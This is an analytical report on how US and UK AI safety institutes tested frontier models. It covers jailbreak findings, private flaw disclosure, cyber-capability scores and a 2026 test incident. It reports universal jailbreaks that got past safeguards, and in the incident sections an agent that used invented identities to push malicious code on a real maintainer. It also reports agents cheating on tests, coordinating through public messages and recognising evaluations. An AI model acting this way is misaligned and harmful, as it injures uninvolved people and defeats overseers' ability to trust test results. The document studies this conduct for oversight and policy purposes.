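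Specialists from other American agencies also helped with the o1 tests. Staff from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the model's attempts at the Cybench challenges and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what the model could do in practice. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The NSA's specialists, at least, therefore saw detailed records of the model's work as well as the final scores. The published report does not include their opinions, although an expert's view of how a model would perform in a real attack may be more useful than its score in a competition.

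The reports also omit any advice the institutes gave the developers and any response the developers made. Nobody outside the institutes and the companies can tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI changed a model or its safeguards because of the tests.

The developers' own documents do not fill these gaps. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* of October 2024 mentions the joint test twice in nearly identical sentences and gives no results. OpenAI's system card has one sentence about it, stating that the institutes tested "a version of the o1 model" and that their evaluations are "not included in this report". Both companies had received initial findings by then. They may have considered the findings too preliminary to publish, or their agreements may have prevented publication.

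The missing results would have changed what readers learned about Claude at launch. Anthropic reported that the upgraded model correctly refused 89% of a set of toxic prompts, down from 96% for its predecessor, and that its wider safety checks had found similar or slightly lower rates of harm. These figures do not conflict with the institutes' results, because deliberate jailbreaks are a harder test. But a customer who read only Anthropic's document would have known that two governments had tested the model, without knowing that both had found its safeguards easy to get past, which became public four weeks later.

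### The anonymous results of May 2024

Six months earlier, on 20 May 2024, the British institute had released results for five models, calling them red, purple, green, blue and yellow instead of using their real names. Government Technology's *UK AI Safety Institute to expand to San Francisco* called the institute the first government-backed body in the world to publish such results. All five models were already available to the public, but Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) could identify them only as products of "major labs", and noted that outsiders did not know whether the institute had used the latest versions.

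AISI's earlier tests resembled the joint ones. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, they included more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology, and tests of cyberattack, autonomous action and resistance to jailbreaks. The institute found that some models had roughly doctoral-level knowledge of chemistry and biology. Several completed the simpler cyber challenges but struggled with advanced ones. AISI (2024) explained that it sometimes used a language model to grade the answers, and compared the grades with those of human markers where necessary.

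Results of this kind can warn people about an industry-wide weakness without embarrassing any one company, which may make developers more willing to cooperate. They are of little use for holding a developer to account, because customers could not avoid the weakest model and no company had to explain a poor result. An international channel might use anonymous summaries to alert every participating government to a newly discovered danger, but reviewers deciding whether a particular laboratory's project deserved an exemption would need to know whose project it was and what it involved.

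### An independent check, up to a point

The joint reports gave outsiders much more detail. They named the models, described the methods at length and included the instructions for the American automated grader. Because Cybench, LAB-Bench and MLAgentBench are public, other researchers could repeat much of the American testing on the released models. The institutes also published some results that were unfavourable to Anthropic.

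The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited the Claude report in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* as evidence of "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. Its criticism of the safeguards was well founded, but its alarm about biology went further than the evidence, since the model had beaten human specialists on only one of five question sets, and narrowly. Readers could judge that for themselves because the institutes had published the scores.

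The check was still limited. It came too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model on its first day, and it covered versions that may have differed from the released ones. Readers could not repeat the private British tests, see the British biology results, or know whether the developers had any say over the contents.

Publication did not become the rule. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, Britain's AISI said it had evaluated more than 30 models since November 2023 and acknowledged that it had so far shared results mainly within government and with AI companies. The public received an independent check on Claude's safeguards and a rougher one on the two models' abilities, but had no assurance of receiving another.

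### Whether short tests could affect a release

Critics of such tests argue that a few weeks are not enough. The Effective Altruism Forum post on Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that in the earlier British test, in June 2024, testers with shallow access might miss a dangerous ability that users, with far more time and better techniques, would eventually find.

The testers largely agreed that time had limited their work. In both reports, they said they expected users to find ways of getting more from the models than the tests had. The British team wrote that, given the time constraints, it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities. It had tried only one agent design, and few of its tasks were difficult enough to challenge a professional. For one hacking skill, it relied partly on earlier work with o1-preview, which could warn a user when an action might set off a network alarm. The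 team inferred that o1 could probably do the same.

The American results suggest that the limits mattered more for o1 than for Claude. Cutting Claude's limit on each Cybench challenge from 100 steps to 50 lowered its success rate by less than 1%, so a higher limit would probably have added little. o1 was still solving new challenges when the other models had levelled off, so the limit may have hidden some of its ability. The institutes also spent much less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person to do it, which is another reason to treat the scores as minimums.

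A short test cannot establish that a model is safe, but it can reveal a danger in time to change a release decision. The British jailbreak worked on the new Claude almost at once because the testers had prepared it in advance. If they had instead found that the model could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, Anthropic would have known before launch and could have delayed the release.

Longer tests before release would still leave part of the problem unsolved. UK AISI has pointed out that a model can gain new abilities after release through new tools, further training for a specialised field, or better agent software from outside developers. The two institutes planned more extensive tests of Claude once it was public, as far as their agreements allowed. Exempt research would also need repeated examination, since a model under study may keep changing. But its reviewers might not face a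 launch date, and could ask a laboratory to pause while they finished.

The developers' rules for releasing models were probably a greater obstacle than the schedule. Anthropic's policy requires stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, once a model's abilities pass set thresholds. Anthropic concluded from its own analysis that the upgraded Claude had not reached them. Proof that users could get past the model's refusals would not by itself have changed that conclusion, however long the testers had spent on it. Under the rule described on the web page for the o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024), OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safety measures. A government finding could have mattered if it had persuaded OpenAI to raise its rating.

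No public evidence shows that the joint tests delayed or changed either release. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to take the results as a judgement on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release.

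## Safeguard flaws reported privately in 2025

In 2025 the same two institutes attacked the safeguards of newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and this time the companies changed their products in response. The companies gave the institutes months of access, the institutes reported flaws privately, and the companies fixed most of the flaws they later described publicly. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which the companies published on the same day in September.

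### What the testers received

The British institute, AISI, had much more access than in the o1 exercise. From May 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of safeguards against biological misuse, models with reduced safeguards, and the company's internal rules on dangerous biology. AISI could also read the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitors, which are models that check conversations and block harmful answers. OpenAI turned off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately, and it stopped its enforcement system from banning their accounts.

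The US institute, by then called CAISI, received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. This gave the institute's team time to learn how the system was built, and they kept attacking it after its release in July.

Anthropic gave both institutes several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are programs designed to detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It also gave them models with different levels of protection, from none to the full set. The testers received descriptions of how the safeguards worked, records of known flaws and detailed lists of forbidden requests. They could also see the classifiers' scores for their messages.

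A criminal would have almost none of what the two companies shared with the testers. Both companies said they shared it because it helped the testers find flaws faster, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the failures would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to find. The number of flaws therefore probably overstates the danger to the public at the time. AISI confirmed in a short post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

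Nearly everything on these lists concerns safeguards. Neither company mentions giving the testers its training methods or its plans for later models. A rival would value that information most, and a reviewer would need it to judge whether a project was exempt research. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the companies also shared training data, but their posts don't mention it. OpenAI also controlled part of the test, since the testers used biology questions that the company had supplied.

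### From report to repair

AISI and OpenAI staff met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack it again. Anthropic kept daily channels open with its testers during critical periods. Neither company describes a deadline for repairs or a procedure for settling disagreements.

OpenAI had already published some of the results in its July system card for ChatGPT Agent and its August *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Several of the flaws were universal jailbreaks, single methods that worked on a wide range of harmful requests.

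| What the institutes tested | Testers | Flaws the company described | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security of ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | 2 | Within one business day |
| Biology safeguards, before ChatGPT Agent's release | CAISI and AISI | 7 universal jailbreaks over four rounds | Complete by the July system card |
| Biology safeguards of GPT-5 | AISI | Several jailbreaks, one of which got past every layer | Unfinished at release for that one |
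| Anthropic's classifiers | CAISI and AISI | Five examples, no total | Patches and one redesign, no times given |

OpenAI also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports between May and August, which probably include the seven jailbreaks. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's code, some by changing how it enforced its rules, and others by retraining its classifiers.

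The two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were the most urgent. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated its user on other websites. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more work it built an attack that succeeded about half the time and reported it immediately. CAISI appears to have found these flaws after the product's release, so the quick repair mattered to people already using it.

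Other repairs took more work. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards in response to one jailbreak, because a patch for that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place. When Anthropic published its post, it was still using another jailbreak to improve its defences.

OpenAI released GPT-5 before it had finished fixing the jailbreak that got past every layer of its safeguards. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. OpenAI made this judgement itself, though it may well be correct.

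### What the public learned

The system card for ChatGPT Agent disclosed the seven jailbreaks without explaining how they worked. OpenAI kept a fuller account in an internal report, partly because some details could help attackers. The September posts added the flaws CAISI had found and described the access both institutes had received.

The governments published very little. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) gave no numbers or details and sent readers to the companies' posts. AISI did the same. The institutes had published their own measurements in 2024, but this time the public had to rely on the companies for information about both the flaws and the repairs. Even AISI's view that OpenAI's safeguards were "substantially strengthened" reached the public through OpenAI.

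AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the July system card, also pointed out that because OpenAI had repaired the flaws testers found, readers could no longer tell how hard it would be to find new ones. OpenAI's September post partly answered this by reporting that, near the end of the work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and triggered many warnings while doing so.

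Later tests suggest that the improvement was real but limited. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), AISI reported in December that safeguards had improved, but that it could still bypass them in every system it had tested. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute developed a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to GPT-5.5 in only six hours. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

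### Why the companies cooperated

Both companies had good reason to want these findings, because a jailbreak that a criminal finds first can cause harm and embarrass the developer. OpenAI had a further reason, because it had decided to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, and its policy required strong enough safeguards before releasing such a model.

The companies could also act on the findings immediately because their models run on their own servers, where a single update protects every user. The reports were easy to check, since the companies' engineers could try an attack before and after the repair.

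Publishing the flaws after fixing them did the companies little harm. Criminals have limited use for an attack that no longer works, and a company that has fixed a flaw can present the episode as evidence of its diligence. Both posts do this, and OpenAI's describes the collaborations as possible models for the industry.

Many people who report flaws get a worse response. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting flaws. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) draws on the writers' own experience of reporting them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. The two write that these developers listen but dispute how serious a flaw is, choose their own timetable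 for repairs and do not promise to act. Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence, because a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. They want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, which gives them a reason to favor this explanation, and they can't show why any particular company stayed silent. Still, the incentive is plausible, because a company has less reason to welcome a report that someone might later use against it.

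Private reporting to one company can also leave others at risk, since some jailbreaks work on several developers' models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI raised this problem in September 2025. They left open how companies should handle such attacks together. An institute that tests several developers' models is well placed to warn them all, if its agreements allow it. Neither institute has said whether it warned one company about flaws it found in the other's safeguards.

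A safeguard flaw can harm a company much more when the government responds with an order. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive told senior US officials that Amazon researchers had got information useful for cyberattacks from Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. The government then barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. It argued that the flaw was narrow and revealed no capability that other public models lacked.

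Anthropic still worked with the government on a repair. The company later reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI's researchers tested the classifier. Cooperation continued after the order, but Anthropic had publicly disputed the finding, which neither company did in its September 2025 post.

### When a report might show a breach

Suppose governments have agreed to limit AI development, and a reviewer finds that a project approved as a safety evaluation has produced a more capable model than the agreement allows. That developer would be in a very different position from OpenAI in July 2025.

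A company might want to hear about an accidental breach. For example, if an employee ran an experiment with more computing power than the permit allowed, managers would want to prevent it from happening again. They would have more reason to report the breach themselves if the penalty for a prompt confession was light. A company that had broken the rules deliberately would already know about the breach and would want to hide it.

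Repair would also be harder. The developer could stop the experiment and delete the model, but an inspector would struggle to prove that no copy remained, and the researchers would still know any better training method they had discovered. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, made the related point in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card that if it had found serious risks of the kinds it was testing for, the best time to act would have passed by the time it received access, because those risks also arise from theft and from use inside the company. A limit on training has the same problem, since a developer breaks it before there is a finished model to test.

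The developer would also have reason to fear publication. Repairing a jailbreak makes a company look responsible, but if a breach became public, the company could lose its exemption and other countries could come to doubt its government. That government might also prefer to keep the breach secret, especially if it had approved the project. In 2025 the institutes and the companies both wanted safer products, but a national institute that found a breach by one of its own country's leading developers would be under pressure to keep it from foreign governments.

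The order of disclosure might also have to change. Testers usually tell the developer about a security flaw first, so that it can fix the flaw before criminals find it. But a developer warned first of a suspected breach could use the time to destroy evidence. Reviewers would need to secure the records before raising the matter, and someone outside the company would have to know from the beginning. These precautions would be hard to combine with the easy weekly meetings that made the 2025 tests productive.

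The 2025 method would suit reports about dangers within exempt research, such as weak security around a reduced-safeguard model. The developer would want to know about the problem, could usually fix it and would have a legitimate reason to keep it quiet until then. But if the office that received these reports also punished breaches, developers might not report flaws that could count against them. Anthropic gave the two institutes its own records of known flaws when neither could fine it or block a release, and it might have shared less with an office that could do both.

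## Britain's tests of Claude Mythos and its incident report

In 2025 the public learned about flaws in AI companies' safeguards mainly from the companies themselves. The British institute published much more of its own work in 2026, the same year the United States moved its model tests out of public view. In April the institute released hacking scores for a model that Anthropic was keeping from general use. In August it reported that agents in one of its own tests had attacked real people and organisations.

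### Scores for a withheld model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model's capabilities had increased so much, Anthropic decided not to make it generally available and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive security work. According to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, faster than either of the joint reports of 2024, although this time readers could not use the model themselves.

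The institute began with hacking challenges similar to those of 2024. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025. The institute averaged the results of five runs and let each run use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

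Separate challenges do not test whether a model can carry out a long attack, so the testers also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker needs 32 steps to go from surveying the network to controlling it fully, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit, so the testers expected it to score better with a higher one.

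The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common protective software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary computing part, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

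These results were out of date within about a month. In May the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Anthropic had already given this version to its partners under the same name, so a reviewer who had examined only the April version would have underestimated the model those companies were using.

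The institute also underestimated how quickly AI cyber capabilities were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

### Results without methods

The April post contains no prompts, no records of the model's attempts and no description of the weaknesses it exploited. Readers learn what the model achieved, how often and on what budget, but they could not use the post to repeat an attack. A tester with privileged access can therefore publish results without revealing attack methods, at least for tests of this kind.

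Some of the other omissions are harder to justify. The institute did not disclose how long it had the model, whether Anthropic had removed any safeguards, or what advice it gave the company, though none of these facts would help a criminal. The post also covers only cyberattacks. Later that month, UK AISI published separate tests of whether pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and other Claude models would sabotage AI safety research. The testers simulated the models' use inside an AI company, which is much closer to exempt research than a hacking contest is.

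Readers also need to know whether the developer could change the text. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing, that its feedback had led only to minor changes, and that they expected different terms in future. The institute's post on Mythos Preview lacks even a brief statement of this kind.

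Outsiders cannot repeat tests whose methods are withheld, although they could repeat much of the American testing in 2024. In April 2026 they had neither the model nor the details of its attempts. A second tester with privileged access can partly make up for this. XBOW, a security firm, tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts and called it "a major advance". It found that the model missed 42% fewer software flaws than Opus 4.6 but did worse on tasks that required judgement. XBOW ran different tests from the institute's, so its results support the institute's general conclusion but not its exact scores.

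The Star reports that the institute still keeps much of its research private. Some of that research may be useful to the state as well as dangerous to publish. The institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

### Do public scores advertise the danger?

A score published without methods might still help criminals and hostile governments. They can use it to decide which model is worth stealing, and they can roughly estimate the cost of an attack from the institute's charts of progress against tokens spent. They can also estimate how long they would have to wait for a similarly capable open-weight model, which anyone can download. In 2026 UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

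The main reply is that Anthropic had already publicised the danger. The institute's scores added little for attackers, who could not get the model anyway, but they gave defenders a reason to act. The post advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, and it warned that more models with similar abilities were likely. Attackers have a strong incentive to follow AI closely and many of their targets do not, so a public warning probably helps defenders more.

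Publication also gave people a way to judge Anthropic's claims. The Decoder reported that some critics considered the restrictions on Mythos Preview overblown or a publicity move. Further praise from Anthropic for its own model would probably not have persuaded them. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* credited the institute's outside assessment with balancing claims that ranged from marketing hype to a major shift.

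This defence is convincing for a model that the developer has announced but withheld, but it is weaker when people can already use the model. The New York Times watched the institute's testers push a chatbot into giving instructions for a biological weapon and, for safety reasons, agreed not to name the chatbot. The name was the hazardous detail because a reader could have used it to look for the same weakness.

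Some exempt research would be even harder to summarise safely. If a laboratory found that a particular change to training made it ten times cheaper, rivals could learn where to look from a single sentence reporting the result. A rule that allowed all results to be published and protected only methods would not prevent this, so someone would have to decide which results could themselves do harm.

### The July incident

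In July 2026 the institute was comparing its existing simulated network with a new one. It did 122 runs on the two networks, using seven models. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only by invitation, accounted for 43 of the runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35.

On the morning of 28 July, security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a public software project unconnected with the test. The institute ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, and its staff then reviewed every run. UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports 19 actions beyond the limits of the test in 10 of the 122 runs, the earliest on 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

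Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, in which an agent running on Mythos 5 invented several identities and used them to press a software maintainer (the person who approves changes to a project) to accept its code. The maintainer refused. A member of the public had also become suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

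The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that some of the attempts came close to succeeding. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, with a 35-page technical report. Before publishing, it notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left and warn the users they had contacted.

### How the institute explained its own part

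The institute wrote that "to some degree, our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour." Staff had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, so the agents had not broken out of a closed environment. Staff did this partly so that the agents could download tools and partly to match what a human attacker could do. They had also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Both choices were common among testers of advanced models.

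Other decisions were harder to defend. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier, weaker models, and it acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It also hadn't told them to avoid using the internet against real people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

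Some of the prompts also contained an error that put the intended solution off limits. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that in 7 of 10 runs with faulty prompts, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden part of the network. The error cannot fully explain the incident, since agents also went beyond the test's limits in some runs with correct prompts.

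The institute's research had given it reason to be careful. On 21 July, four days before the first of the 19 actions, it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability tests. In April it had reported an experiment in which an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. So an office that tests capable agents could leak a developer's secrets through the agents, even if all its staff were discreet.

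The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators suspected the incidents reported at the time were a stunt to show off the developers' products. That seems unlikely in the British case, because the institute had to explain why its machines had been used against strangers, and much of its report is about its own mistakes.

### Two investigations, one disputed conclusion

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, though they had shared findings while they worked. According to the institute's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a small number of researchers at each organisation could study the full records of the attack, while a larger group saw copies without the sensitive details. This is a working example of confidential disclosure, although here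 the government body held the material and the company needed to see it.

Both teams replayed the attack in simulation and changed what the model knew. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and focuses on the most serious. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from early points. The rate fell to 13% when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped in only 2% of replays, and only 5% when the record showed that it was dealing with real developers.

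The institute's team started from the moment just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed. But when they asked the model directly in the same situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

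Anthropic's early replays gave different results, but the two sets are compatible because the teams intervened at different points. A reminder about harm made a large difference before the model had settled on the attack and very little afterwards. This suggests that testers should not count on correcting an agent halfway through.

Anthropic and the institute disagree mainly about newer models. In Anthropic's replays, its later models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, and XenoSpectrum reported that the company thought better training might have contributed. The institute also found an improvement when it gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios each and counted how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

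| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Järviniemi and colleagues declined to conclude that Anthropic's newer models were safer. Those models were much more likely to recognise that their behaviour was being tested, whereas Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in real use. The figures for OpenAI's models have a different problem, because GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

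The institute's caution seems justified. Anthropic's replays were also simulations, so it is hard to tell from them whether a model has better values or is better at detecting tests. The results also depend heavily on the scenario. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported another Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs. The institute's 0.3% measured something different, but anyone who saw only that figure would have been too reassured.

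The institute had unusually deep access to the models it studied. It could read the full written reasoning of every model, and it ran them all with their filters against hacking turned off. But it lacked information about how the companies had trained the models, and gave this as one reason it could not confidently explain their behaviour. Reviewers of exempt research would have the same problem whenever a developer claimed that a new training method had made a model safer.

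### Who checks the tester

The outside check created a danger of its own in this incident, because the institute had connected to the internet models with fewer protections than the public versions. This complicates the argument that confidential access makes AI development safer by adding such a check. Strangers who had not agreed to take part helped stop the test from doing damage.

Replacing government testers with private ones would not solve this, because the danger comes from running capable models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic described four similar incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* described another case at Irregular, a private firm that tests models for OpenAI.

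After the incident, the institute began to build live monitoring and finer limits on network access, and it scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic has said that the institute also committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. In UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute adopted the principle that a test environment must prevent harm regardless of how the models behave.

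These changes are sensible, but the institute investigated itself and chose them. Anthropic's parallel report was a useful partial check because Anthropic, unlike the institute, would look better if the test were mainly at fault rather than the model. Anthropic did point out that the faulty instructions had made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed by permitted means. But it also called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", which was unlikely to help it commercially. The institute has since begun sharing its records with METR for an independent review, which should be a stronger check if METR can publish its findings.

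A tester that causes an accident can also lose the cooperation it depends on. eWeek reported that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents, and the institute later had no access to Mythos 5.1 for a time. The Record noted that the incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. The British institute answered the disclosure question by publishing its incident report within a week. It could do so because the people affected were mostly private developers and its own government had little reason to object.

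The same accident would be more dangerous in an international channel. If an agent under test in one country attacked a company in a rival country, the rival government might well take it for a deliberate operation, particularly if the testers worked closely with an intelligence service. To clear itself, the testing office would need to have warned that government within hours and kept records it could inspect, because the office's own report would not be enough.

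## The United States moves model testing out of public view

During 2026 the US government gained earlier access to more unreleased AI models and told the public less about them. In May the US institute was still announcing new agreements and reporting how many evaluations it had done. By December the White House had written rules for reviewing new models but refused to publish the rules. The institute was by then publishing assessments only of Chinese models, and some of its staff reportedly answered to the White House.

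### Agreements with five developers

On 5 May 2026 the institute, then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said officials had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson who described the two older partnerships as ongoing under "updated MOUs". NIST does not appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements.

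The announcement did show that testing had become routine. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. The agreements supported testing in classified settings, and developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. In 2024 the American testers had reported using such a model only to grade answers, but by 2026 they were using these models to measure dangerous abilities directly.

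Microsoft also reached an agreement with the British institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint research on evaluation methods alongside national security tests.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the Commerce Department removed the American announcement from its website the same month, without explanation. The testing apparently continued, since two people familiar with the institute's work told Transformer that it was still examining frontier models.

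### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order's official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers model testing in one short section, which gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work, while NIST, the US institute's parent agency, had only a consulting role.

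Officials would first develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. They would also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order does not indicate where that threshold should be. Cyberattack is the only danger it mentions, so the ability to help design a pathogen or automate AI research would not make a model "covered". The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this approach with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public.

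The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government would choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore come before the partners get the model, possibly well before the public can use it.

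An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew that version after technology executives had already gathered at the White House for the signing. It interprets the shorter period as a response to worries that the order could lead to federal regulation.

Access under the framework is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Cooper and colleagues consider these protections critical for developers worried about foreign spies or public records requests, and advise companies to insist on firm assurances before handing over a model. That seems like good advice, because the order leaves the content of the protections to the framework and creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer whose secrets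 leaked would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

The limit on use may matter more than the promise not to disclose. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order and the memorandum as related. They do not establish that an agency may keep using a model it received for review, but they show that the government wants to use such models as well as examine them.

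The order is unclear about which decision belongs to the NSA director. It directs officials to determine the threshold and to share "such assessments" with developers and researchers "as appropriate". It then assigns "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with several other officials. Cooley takes this to mean the decision that a particular model is covered. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took it to mean the decision about when to share assessments. The phrase could also refer to the threshold itself, since the order's previous sentence requires officials to "determine" it. Even on Budd's reading, the director's power covers sharing with developers and researchers, and the order has no rule about what the public may see.

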